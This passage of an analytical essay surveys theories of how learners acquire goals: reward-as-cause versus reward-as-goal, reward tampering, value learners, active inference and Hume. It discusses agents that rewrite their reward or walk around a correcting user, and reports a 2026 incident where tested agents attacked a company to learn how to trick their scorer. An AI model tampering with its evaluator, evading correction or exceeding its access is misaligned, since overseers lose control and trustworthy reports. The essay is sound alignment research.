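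A rough count supports them both. The human genome has something like 25,000 genes and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, so the genome can't specify everything an adult will want. But the count doesn't rule out hardwiring for any particular want, since a few hardwired preferences would take up little of the genome.

Whether the genome specifies a value directly depends largely on what counts as direct. Evolution could have given children a tendency to watch certain things and to find certain experiences upsetting, so that nearly all of them end up afraid of death. That fear could be described as learned, or as specified indirectly by the genome. Twin studies find that many human values are partly heritable, but this doesn't settle the question, because genes could affect values by changing the strength of innate rewards or the speed of learning. Turner's argument is good evidence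 that the genome has to work through learning, but weaker evidence of how far learning can depart from what the genome makes likely.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal. Turner, who did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks this description has led people to expect a sufficiently clever learner to have the signal itself as its goal. He argues that trained systems do not, in general, optimize for reward.

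His argument is easiest to see in *policy-gradient* training, a model-free method that adjusts a system's choices directly. In its simplest form, the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *R*, and changes its weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the policy, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, and α is a small step size. If the reward is higher than the baseline, the update makes the action more likely in similar situations. Reward appears only as a multiplier on the update. The network doesn't need to receive *R* as an input, and it may finish training without any representation of it.

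Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. Suppose the robot later discovers that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened computations about trash, not about the button, so it has no evident reason to. It may also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a system that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, which is a bad outcome by its current values.

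Turner argues that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should end up selecting systems that want reward. If the only way to get reward is to reach a goal square, and the goal square is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward. Evolution selected for descendants, yet it produced people who want food, company and status, and who use contraception.

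Some theorems also show that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner tries everything often enough. Turner points out that under those conditions a person would inevitably discover cocaine and then travel across the world to get it. Real learners can't explore like that, because anything that tried every possible action would soon die.

None of this rules out a learner that wants reward. If somebody eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment can strengthen that thought along with the thoughts about pizza. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake. He also guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his view, though pleasure and the brain's reward signal may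 not be the same thing. He claims that a desire for reward would usually be weaker than other desires because it tends to form after them.

This timing argument is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins and could therefore already have reward-related thoughts for it to strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked these models. He now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

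### Does planning change the answer?

In a note added to his essay in September 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training. This restriction matters here because a planner predicts the consequences of actions it has never tried, rather than only repeating what past rewards have strengthened. Those untried actions could include interfering with its own evaluator.

Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about model-based systems, with some exceptions. One is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by Marcus Hutter that can't be run on a real computer. It seeks reward by definition, because it chooses whichever actions have the highest expected reward. Turner suspects that whether a system seeks reward depends mainly on how much of its computation goes into search when it chooses an action.

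AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which is given the rules, has been the main test case in this dispute. Its search uses a network's estimates of the value of board positions. In Turner's view, reward trained those estimates, and the system as a whole might be pursuing something that merely correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. Opponents argue that search corrects the estimates. They say a deep enough search removes any bias toward capturing pieces because it reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. Go and chess programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory when that makes a win more certain.

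I think the opposing argument is right about winning, but winning isn't the same as the reward signal. AlphaZero searches over board positions, and no move can change the reward the computer records except by changing the result of the game, so it never has to choose between winning and a higher reward. A planner acting in the physical world might have to, because the computer that calculates its reward is part of that world.

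### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that have this choice. They distinguish the *intended* reward function, which encourages the task the designer wants done, from the *implemented* one, typically a program on a nearby computer. An agent tampers with its reward function if it inappropriately influences that program, either by changing it or by interfering with the user's updates to it. An agent can also tamper with the program's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver, use it to appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

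The older name for much of this is *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, and some neglected to eat. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower test, under which an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can and doing so would increase the reward it observes. By this test, a planner that maximises observed reward may have an instrumental goal to tamper, because tampering is another way to raise the total.

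Their remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, is to change what the planner adds up. Write Θ<sub>t</sub> for the settings of the implemented reward function at time *t*, and *S*<sub>t</sub> for the state of the world at that time. At the present time *k*, the two kinds of planner maximise the expected value of

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)}_{\text{standard}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)}_{\text{present reward function}}$$

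The standard planner scores each future state by whatever reward function will be in force then, so it gains by installing one that gives higher rewards. The second planner scores every future state by its current reward function. If that function rewards diamonds, a future in which the planner has rewritten the function and gathered no diamonds scores zero.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its observed reward is

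$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal})$$

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. The agent can change the settings in two ways. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings. If it steps on one of two special squares, it flips the corresponding setting between −1 and +1.

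An agent that scores future states by its current reward function may act inconsistently over time if that function changes. It could spend ten steps bringing in rocks and then, after a correction, spend ten more taking them out. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* (TI). A *TI-considering* agent predicts that a changed function will change its later choices, and plans accordingly. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep following its current function, even if that function is about to change.

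The table shows what each agent does in the grid and the reward for each step after the agent has finished moving things. To keep the sums simple, the grid has only one rock and one diamond to collect.

| Agent | What happens to the settings | Gathers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agent sets both to +1 | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Present function, TI-considering | Agent keeps the mistaken settings | Rock | 1 | −1 |
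| Present function, TI-ignoring | User corrects them | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent never rewrites its settings, but it does worst by the designer's standard. It predicts that meeting the user would make it stop gathering rocks, which its current reward function scores as a loss, so it walks around the user. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, because the designer was relying on the agent not to avoid the correction. The TI-ignoring agent also starts out wanting rocks, but its plan ignores the coming correction. It crosses the user's square, gets the right settings, and gathers diamonds.

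This success depends partly on the map. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or look for them, so if the user's square were in a far corner, the agent would presumably go on collecting rocks.

Turner's trash robot declines to press the button because doing so would change its values, which is how the TI-considering agent reasons too. His explanation of why a clever learner wouldn't wirehead therefore also implies that the robot would have a reason to stop its trainer from changing its values, even when those values are wrong. Pope has similarly said that such an AI would probably want control of the button to protect its current values.

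### What the remedy assumes

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions about the implemented reward function. It must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It must be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can't learn from it how the world will change. And it must be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the settings of the reward function. If all three hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. The first and third are enough to ensure that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

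Each assumption could fail in practice. If other people can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by rewriting it to look cooperative. If users react to changes in the function, a TI-considering agent may alter it to see how they respond. The proofs also concern idealised agents. Everitt and colleagues derive them from causal diagrams and leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work.

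An agent can score imagined futures by its present reward function only if it can consult that function. PlaNet can't, because it consults a learned prediction of reward instead. Suppose a camera system issues reward whenever it registers a clean floor, and PlaNet's reward model has only seen clean floors and the camera's signal together. The model might have learned to respond to clean floors, or to anything that would make the camera register one, including a photograph of one held in front of the lens. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well. Everitt and colleagues' remedy works once the evaluator responds to the right thing, but it doesn't ensure that the evaluator does so. They say that designers would still have to specify a good reward function.

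### Dewey's value learner and Hibbard's model-based utility

Two proposals from 2011 approached the problem by changing where the score comes from. Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learners would rearrange the world to get reward whether or not this served the people who built them. His alternative was a *value learner*, an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is the right one and learns about it from experience. In simplified form, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

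$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where *h* is a possible history of actions and observations and *U* is a candidate utility function. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or to her home. Suppose that the drone puts the probability that she wants it at work at 0.7, and that the right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Flying to her workplace is worth 0.7. Phoning her first would be worth almost 1, so the drone has a reason to find out what she wants.

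The danger is in the term *P*(*U* | *h*), which depends on a history that the drone helps to create. If its learning rule would count a forged message as proof that she is at home, and home is nearer, the drone has an incentive to forge one. Everitt and colleagues therefore want the learning process to be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent's actions can't change the utility function it expects to end up with. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent with such a process goes straight to a user it knows to be trustworthy, wherever the user is, and then gathers diamonds. But designers must tell it how a user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and can't learn the connection from data. It might also try to learn faster in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

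Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses agents that deceive their own senses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a *delusion box*, a device through which an agent can replace its observations with anything it likes. If the agent estimates that the box exists with probability *p*, and its average reward without the box is *r* out of a maximum of 1, then using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). When *r* is 0.8, using the box is sure to be worth more once *p* exceeds about 0.83, and an agent can become more certain than that by exploring.

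Hibbard's answer was to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world rather than from its observations. He used the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote but which he believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared whether they were happy, and he used his mental model of them to judge that they were. A film of happy dogs would have changed what he saw but not what he believed about his own dogs. Similarly, an agent whose utility depends on its model has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

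The difficulty is that nobody knows what the learned model will look like before the agent has learned it. Hibbard suggested giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, to match against structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He supported the idea with two worked examples but didn't prove that it would hold for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues add that the meaning of the model's internal states can change during training. One version might represent 90% confidence that the dogs are at home as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might use the same pair for 90% confidence that they are out. A utility function defined on those numbers would then favour the opposite outcome.

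### A case involving real agents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing on computer-security tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents' most common stated reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it, while some agents said they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and shared infrastructure.

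The incident gives good reason to take reward tampering seriously in real systems. These systems modelled the process that would judge them and put a lot of work into influencing it. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers; METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

The agents' investigation of the scorer doesn't show that they wanted a high score for its own sake. Turner counts an agent as a reward-seeker if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, which they couldn't have completed whatever they wanted. An agent that cared only about its score and one that wanted to be recorded as having finished its work could both have investigated the scorer. The scorer was also part of a test and may not have supplied any reward in training.

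This evidence is limited because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, and because METR relied heavily on AI systems, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. One question The Decoder lists for a fuller investigation is whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. Without an answer, the case does not show how the agents came to act as they did towards their evaluator.

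### How long reward should keep shaping desires

Byrnes sees a further problem for anyone building a planner that resembles the brain. Each new reward would adjust the planner's learned desires, so someone has to decide when to stop the adjustments. He thinks that stopping too early or too late can cause trouble.

If the desires are adjusted too much, they come to match the reward function, including its errors. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that detects clutter. At first it values a tidy room. One day it happens to push a pile of toys under a rug, the camera registers a clean floor, and the robot gets its full reward. Over the years it finds more such tricks, and each one moves its desires a little further from tidy rooms and towards whatever makes the camera register a clean floor. Byrnes counts wireheading as an extreme case of this.

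When reward adjusts the desires too little, they stay as early experience left them. If all the clutter in the robot's first month was toys, the robot may have learned to value toy-free floors and not care about broken glass. This is a form of goal misgeneralization. More reward would have corrected it, as long as the camera correctly identified glass.

Byrnes considers it too crude a compromise to train for a while and then switch off the updates, which would also stop useful learning. He doesn't think the brain separates means from ends. In a planner built the same way, freezing its terminal goals would also freeze its judgment of which tools and routes are worth using. A designer might instead block only certain updates, such as those that follow an unexpected way of getting reward from the camera, but that would require a way to tell a trick from a good new idea. A reward function that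 could do this reliably would have had fewer errors to exploit in the first place.

People sometimes keep rewards from reshaping their own desires. Someone who refuses to try heroin because she predicts it would change what she wants is acting like Everitt and colleagues' TI-considering agent, and most of us would say she is right. But the same method can protect a prejudice, as when a man won't meet anyone from a group he despises because he might come to like them.

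### Where shard theorists and Byrnes part

Byrnes, Pope and Turner all think the genome mostly can't attach value directly to learned concepts, and that reward does this through credit assignment. They also agree that a learner can know exactly what would produce a reward without wanting it, as Byrnes's indifference to cocaine shows. None of them thinks people simply pursue a signal in their own heads.

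Byrnes and shard theory differ more in emphasis than in mechanism. Byrnes wants to know which innate drives the brain has, because he thinks a learner without the right ones could have the same experiences as a kind person and not become kind. Shard theory puts more weight on the order and setting in which rewards arrive. Two children with the same drives could form different values early on, and those values would then influence which friends they make and which rewards they later receive.

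Turner therefore expects the values that form first to steer the learner away from experiences that would replace them, so that reward gradually loses influence over the learner. Byrnes gives more weight to the evaluator's continuing corrections, which can keep moving the learner's desires towards whatever the evaluator rewards. On both accounts the planner's goals originate outside it, but the accounts differ on how much control the planner has over later changes to those goals. There are human examples of both outcomes. Many people never take a drug they know they would enjoy, while others take it once, with no intention of changing what they care about, and end up organising their lives around getting more.

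## The view that the world model itself contains the goals

The theories of Byrnes, Pope and Turner all require reward to turn something a learner can think about into something it wants. Other theories explain this mostly through the world model. They hold that part of what a person or animal has learned to predict, such as how a decent neighbour behaves or how warm a healthy body is, can itself be a goal.

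### Planning backwards from an outcome

Instead of scoring what each action would lead to, a planner can suppose that some outcome *g* has come about and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions probably led there:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{P(g \mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(g \mid a')\,P(a')}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability of each action before the planner assumes anything about the outcome. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls this approach *planning as inference* and traces it to a 2003 paper by Hagai Attias.

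The animal from earlier has a plan A that yields water with probability 0.9 and a plan B that yields food with probability 0.5. If it initially gives both plans equal probability, then conditioning on drinking leads it to infer plan A with certainty, and conditioning on eating leads it to infer plan B, without any scores. But the animal could also condition on ending up with nothing, and the same rule would then give plan B a probability of 0.83, so choosing what to condition on has replaced choosing the scores.

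Conditioning on success can also make a planner too optimistic. Nuijten and colleagues describe how the inference favours sequences of events in which the planner gets lucky. For goals that come in degrees, a common method gives an outcome with reward *r* a weight proportional to *e<sup>r</sup>*. A guaranteed reward of 4 has a weight of about 55. A gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing has a weight of about 221, although its expected reward is only 0.1. In 2024, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that treats chance as something the planner can't influence. The corrected procedure essentially maximizes expected reward, so it needs a reward function again.

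### Values learned by prediction

In 2023, Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, published an account of human values that uses this kind of planning. He expected many details to be wrong but thought the central point was true.

In Millidge's account, people learn most of their values the way a language model learns language, by predicting what comes next. Children hear adults praise, blame and justify themselves all day. To predict this talk well, they need concepts such as fairness and loyalty, much as they need the concept of a chair. He thinks these concepts reflect a person's culture far more than innate drives.

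The drives still dominate when somebody is hungry or cold. But most people in rich countries can satisfy such needs easily, and Millidge thinks innate rewards then become too sparse to determine what to do next, so people fall back on the world model. The planning regions at the front of the cortex condition it on an idea such as "what I should do", and it fills in the rest, much as it would complete a familiar sentence. A father with a free Saturday might take his daughter to the park because he has learned to expect that of a good father, without comparing how rewarding different ways of spending the day would be.

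Millidge's second route runs through the reward system. The brain regions that release dopamine, which he treats as the carrier of reward signals, receive input from the cortex. This input can cancel a false alarm, as when someone realises that a snake is only a photograph. He suggests it can also reward acting on an abstract concept. The cortex would then help train itself, and an idea that people picked up from others could come to motivate them in its own right.

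Valence can also spread between concepts. Suppose someone approves of lower taxes and keeps hearing people defend them alongside opposition to wind farms. Learning to predict what she hears is enough to bring the two positions closer together in her world model. Because the reward system generalizes across neighbouring ideas, she may come to oppose wind farms without having heard an argument against them. Millidge uses this to explain why logically unrelated political opinions come in bundles, and why repetition works as propaganda. It also helps explain why a book or a conversation can change what people value, which is difficult to account for if goals are fixed.

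This view explains the content of people's values better than it explains why people act on them. Someone steeped in a culture can predict what a saint or a gangster would do. A language model trained on the same culture's writing can continue a story about either, which makes such models a natural test of the view. But the ability to predict both doesn't explain why a person conditions on "what I should do" rather than "what a gangster would do". Millidge argues that upbringing pairs words like "right" and "good" with approval, so the reward system already scores them highly. In his account, value concepts have no valence of their own until such associations supply it. The world model therefore provides candidate goals, and reward still helps to select among them.

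### Byrnes's exchange with Millidge

Byrnes replied to Millidge in public, and they turned out to disagree less than it had first seemed. Byrnes mainly objected to the idea that innate rewards matter much less once people are fed and warm. A comfortable person still wants to impress her friends, and Byrnes puts this in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge agreed that higher status is innately rewarding, but pointed out that what earns it depends on culture, so the same drive could lead one person to give her money away and another to show it off. He doubted that the drive directly explains nearly everything people do.

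Byrnes accepted the word "directly". He feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he is sure nobody would catch him. He thinks social drives and the situations he happened to be in gave him this desire, and that it's no longer just a means to an end. So both of them think a value can persist after the reward that created it is gone.

Byrnes also objected to Millidge's emphasis on language, arguing that when a word has two meanings, people can easily value one and not the other. Millidge replied that he had meant abstract concepts in general, which he thinks mostly correspond to language.

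They also disagreed about why many people say they want to live less by habit and more by deliberate plans. Byrnes suspected that much of this wish comes from the drive for status. He used the blogger Scott Alexander's example of someone who likes the idea of studying Swahili but dislikes the studying, and so keeps intending to do it and never does. If Byrnes is right, even the wish to live by one's ideals comes largely from an innate drive.

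Another reader doubted that the world model is as neutral as Millidge's account requires, since reward steers what the model learns. Millidge conceded that a person's goals affect what she pays attention to, but still thought the model was shaped mostly by prediction.

Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment. Byrnes's experience with sociopaths somewhat supports his view, because the ones he has known seem to have learned the cultural concepts without acquiring the motive. Millidge could answer that the concepts never became tied to reward in these people. That answer fits his theory, but it implies that ideas become goals by being tied to reward.

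Much of the remaining disagreement is about which parts of the brain to study. Byrnes studies the hypothalamus and brainstem, while Millidge thinks the cortical circuits that predict reward from concepts matter most. Byrnes said he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected advanced AI to grow out of language models, as he thought Millidge did.

### Goals as expectations

*Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, takes the idea further by describing goals as a kind of prediction. It treats perception, learning and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an agent's model predicts and what the agent observes. An agent can revise its model or act to make its prediction come true. A goal is a *prior preference*, an outcome to which the agent's model assigns a high probability. For example, a person's model assigns a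 high probability to a body temperature near 37 °C, so a chill is surprising, and the person can reduce the surprise by putting on a coat.

To choose between plans, the agent calculates the *expected free energy* of each one and favours the lowest. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, splits this quantity into two terms. In the notation used earlier,

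$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\ln C(o)}_{\text{preference}} \;-\; \underbrace{I(a)}_{\text{information}}$$

*C*(*o*) is the prior preference, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Its logarithm is zero for an outcome the agent treats as certain and falls steeply for outcomes it treats as unlikely, so plans that lead to unlikely outcomes receive a large penalty. *I*(*a*) is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to reduce its uncertainty about the present state of the world or about how the world works.

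Suppose an agent can visit one of two wells, and the only outcomes are water and no water. The agent already knows that the familiar well gives water with probability 0.8 on any visit, so another visit would teach it nothing. The new well is either always wet or always dry, with equal probability, so one visit would reveal which. The information gained from that visit is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent's prior preference is 0.9 for water and 0.1 for no water, the preference term for the new well is 1.20, and *G* is 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51. The table lists *G* for several prior preferences.

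| Prior preference for water | *G* of familiar well | *G* of new well | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.61 | Familiar |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.51 | New |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | New |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.51 | New |

The agent's beliefs about the wells are the same in every row. With a preference of 0.9 it gives up some chance of water to learn, and with 0.99 it doesn't. In the last row it prefers not to find water, and the new well is more likely to be dry.

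In the third row, the agent has no preference about water, so its options would tie under the expected-score formula, but the information term still makes it choose the new well. Active inference therefore supplies one terminal goal, learning, whatever the prior preferences are. This fits the earlier suggestion that curiosity might belong to the cortex itself.

Kouw tested planners of this kind in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the centre, one of two arms usually gives a reward and the other usually a loss, and a cue at a third location reveals which is which. Over 200 trials, the agent that minimized expected free energy visited the cue every time and always reached the better arm. A comparison method that places no value on information reached it in 82% of trials. The comparison is weak because that method plans as if its uncertainty will disappear without any need to gather information.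 A reward maximizer that planned for what it might learn could also value the cue as a means to the reward. The agent's preference for the reward also came from Kouw, who set its prior preferences to 0.998 for the reward, 0.001 for a loss and 0.001 for nothing.

### The dark room

Critics of active inference asked early on why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing would contradict its predictions.

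Friston and his colleagues replied that surprise depends on the creature's model. Human beings don't expect to spend their lives in the dark without food, so someone who stayed in the room would soon observe hunger, which is very improbable under her model. In the formula, *C*(hunger) is tiny, so its logarithm is a large penalty. The information term also favors leaving, because she would learn nothing in a room where nothing happens.

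The reply answers the objection as critics posed it, but by giving the creature particular expectations. A cave fish also has a predictive brain, and it stays in the dark. If the difference between the fish and a person lies in *C*, then minimizing surprise doesn't explain why either seeks what it seeks. To explain that, we would have to know how each came to have its prior preference.

Calling this preference an expectation also stretches the word. An ordinary expectation changes with the evidence. Someone who has lived with chronic pain for ten years expects pain tomorrow, yet still wants it to stop. If her prior preference followed the evidence, she'd come to want the pain. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that researchers in the field use the same symbol for the probability of an observation and the preference over observations, although the two usually differ. It also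 notes that in most cases the preference stays constant while the agent runs. So an active-inference agent typically updates one distribution as it learns and keeps another fixed, and the fixed one functions as an evaluator.

An agent can also lack a preference. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) describes a planner in which having no prior preference about something amounts to preferring whatever the agent predicts. For example, an agent with no preference about temperature would treat a predicted frost as what it preferred. If a world model supplied its own preferences in this way, every future it predicted would satisfy them.

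### When it matches reward maximization

A little algebra shows how close prior preferences are to rewards. Suppose a designer has a reward function *R* and sets the preference so that better outcomes count as more probable:

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\beta R(o)}}{Z} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(a) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid a] - I(a) + \ln Z$$

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice. The number β sets the weight of reward relative to information. When β is large enough, reward outweighs information wherever two plans differ in expected reward. If water has a reward of 1 and no water a reward of 0, raising the prior preference for water from 0.9 to 0.99 raises β from 2.2 to 4.6, which was enough to send the agent back to the familiar well.

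Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report a more general result by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues. For agents that use sophisticated inference, a recursive kind of planning that considers what they will believe at later steps, minimizing expected free energy implies maximizing reward. This holds in problems with a fixed number of steps, even when the agent sees only part of the situation.

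Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution effectively means designing a reward function. They say someone generally has to do this in advance, because the agents usually can't learn what they should do. *JAXbounce* (2026) follows this practice. Its agent plays a game like Pong, and its preference distribution is a bell curve centred on the signal that the ball has hit the paddle.

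Torresan and colleagues also showed how much an agent's behaviour depends on the exact form of its preference. They trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. When they specified a target square for every step, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents that received only the final target succeeded less often but found all six shortest routes. These agents also sometimes favoured plans they had barely tried. A good route to the corner passes through squares that the preference treats as improbable, and each of these incurs a definite penalty. When an agent cannot predict where a plan leads, its predictions cover the whole grid, including the target, so the penalty at each step can be smaller.

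### Distance from a setpoint

Some theories put goals inside the learner without describing them as predictions. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield raised what they called the reward paradox. Reinforcement learning assumes that the environment provides a reward, as a video game awards points, but outside the laboratory the environment doesn't provide one. The taste of an apple is just another observation, and the animal has to work out for itself what that taste is worth.

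The two Oxford psychologists propose that an animal represents its present internal state θ and a desired state θ*, or *setpoint*, on several dimensions at once, such as food, water and warmth. In people the dimensions might also include money, health and moral worth. Reward is then the amount by which the animal has moved closer:

$$\delta_t = \lVert \theta_t - \theta^{*} \rVert_k, \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

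When *k* is 2, this is straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water is 5 away from its setpoint. One unit of water reduces the distance to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, and one unit of food reduces it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The thirstier the animal is, the more rewarding water is, without any change in what the animal knows about water. The formula also favours mixtures. For an animal 4 units short of both, one unit of each gives a reward of 1.41, while two units of food give 1.18.

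The theory gives an appealing account of long-term plans. A student who compared every possible career by its total expected reward would never finish. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she instead adopts a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then chooses actions that bring her closer to it, such as studying for exams or turning down a party. They also cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a fixed sum and then go home, even on days when fares are plentiful.

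Juechems and Summerfield's own experiment offers some support for this view. People stocking a virtual zoo tended to add whichever animal they had fewer of, though the game rewarded this choice by paying them according to the smaller count. Other findings fit the view less well. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

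Under this proposal, an animal needs no outside source of points, but it still scores outcomes. An animal that minimizes δ maximizes a *U* equal to −δ. The theory adds that *U* depends on the animal's internal state and that setpoints determine where *U* is highest.

### What selects the outcome

A world model represents far more outcomes than the agent wants. For example, it can represent an empty stomach as well as a full one. Conditioning, prior preferences and setpoints each describe how an agent pursues an outcome once something has selected that outcome as a goal.

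Friston's followers, like Juechems and Summerfield, can appeal to evolution to explain basic needs. Animals that treated starvation as normal would have left few descendants. This is a good answer, but Byrnes gives it too. Their accounts differ from his mainly in where they put the inherited information, which could be in a prior preference or a setpoint instead of a brainstem circuit.

Millidge says people's goals come from their culture, which explains why people in different places pursue different things. But a culture contains advertisements, sermons and crime novels, and someone who absorbs them all acts on only some. Either her drives determine which ones she acts on, as Byrnes would say, or values she has already acquired do, and then those values need an explanation too.

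A more inventive answer is that an agent learns its preferences from its own behaviour. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes work in which agents learn preferred states from previous experience. In a simple version, the agent counts how often it has been in each state and prefers the common ones. An agent that had spent 70 of 100 days in the shade would prefer shade to sun by 0.7 to 0.3, and would then seek more shade. Something like this may explain why people grow fond of the town they live in. But it can't fully explain preferences, because an animal that went hungry for its first year would learn to prefer hunger. The preference for shade would also have started with whatever first sent the agent there, whether chance or an inherited reflex.

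Agents can also infer a prior preference from expert demonstrations, as in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021). The designer no longer has to write the preference down, but the agent's goal now comes from the expert.

These answers put the goal inside the planner in different senses.

| Account | In place | In origin | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millidge's cultural values | Mostly inside, as concepts in the world model, though the reward system also scores them | Outside: culture and innate drives | Partly inside: people can reconsider an idea or choose what to read |
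| Prior preferences | Inside the planner's calculation, usually as a separate fixed distribution | Outside: evolution, a designer or an expert; if learned from the agent's own behaviour, its history | Usually outside: constant while the agent runs |
| Setpoints for hunger and thirst | Inside, on the animal's map of its own state | Outside: innate | Mostly outside |
| Setpoints such as a career | Inside, on the same map | Unclear | Largely inside: people can drop them |

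Only the career has much chance of also originating in the world model, and Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals. If people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. They suggest that people may reason from simple needs to more complex goals, which would make the career instrumental, at least at first. They also think that friends and advertisers suggest many goals, and that the choice is probably partly arbitrary and partly related to a person's sense of who she is.

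## Whether reasoning alone can supply a goal

Someone can reason her way from simpler needs to wanting a particular career, but that goal still depends on those needs. A stronger possibility is that she could reason her way to a terminal goal without starting from any earlier want. David Hume denied this in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and philosophers still argue about whether he was right.

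### Hume's two claims

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, divides reasoning into two kinds. One compares ideas, as mathematics does, and the other discovers causes and effects. He thinks neither moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle a debt. Learning that one thing causes another can change what a person does if she already wants or fears one of them, but not if she is indifferent to both.

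He also argues that a passion, which for him covers desires and emotions, isn't a copy of anything and so can't be true or false. Since reasoning deals only with truth and falsehood, no desire strictly conflicts with it, not even a preference for the world's destruction over a scratched finger. Reasoning can still remove a desire that rests on a mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit stops wanting it after learning that it tastes bad. In a planner, this correction would change *P*, the predicted outcome of eating the fruit, and leave *U*, the value of a pleasant taste, unchanged.

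Hume argues that people often seem to act on reason against desire because some desires are so calm that we mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, which he considers instincts, so his position is close to Byrnes's.

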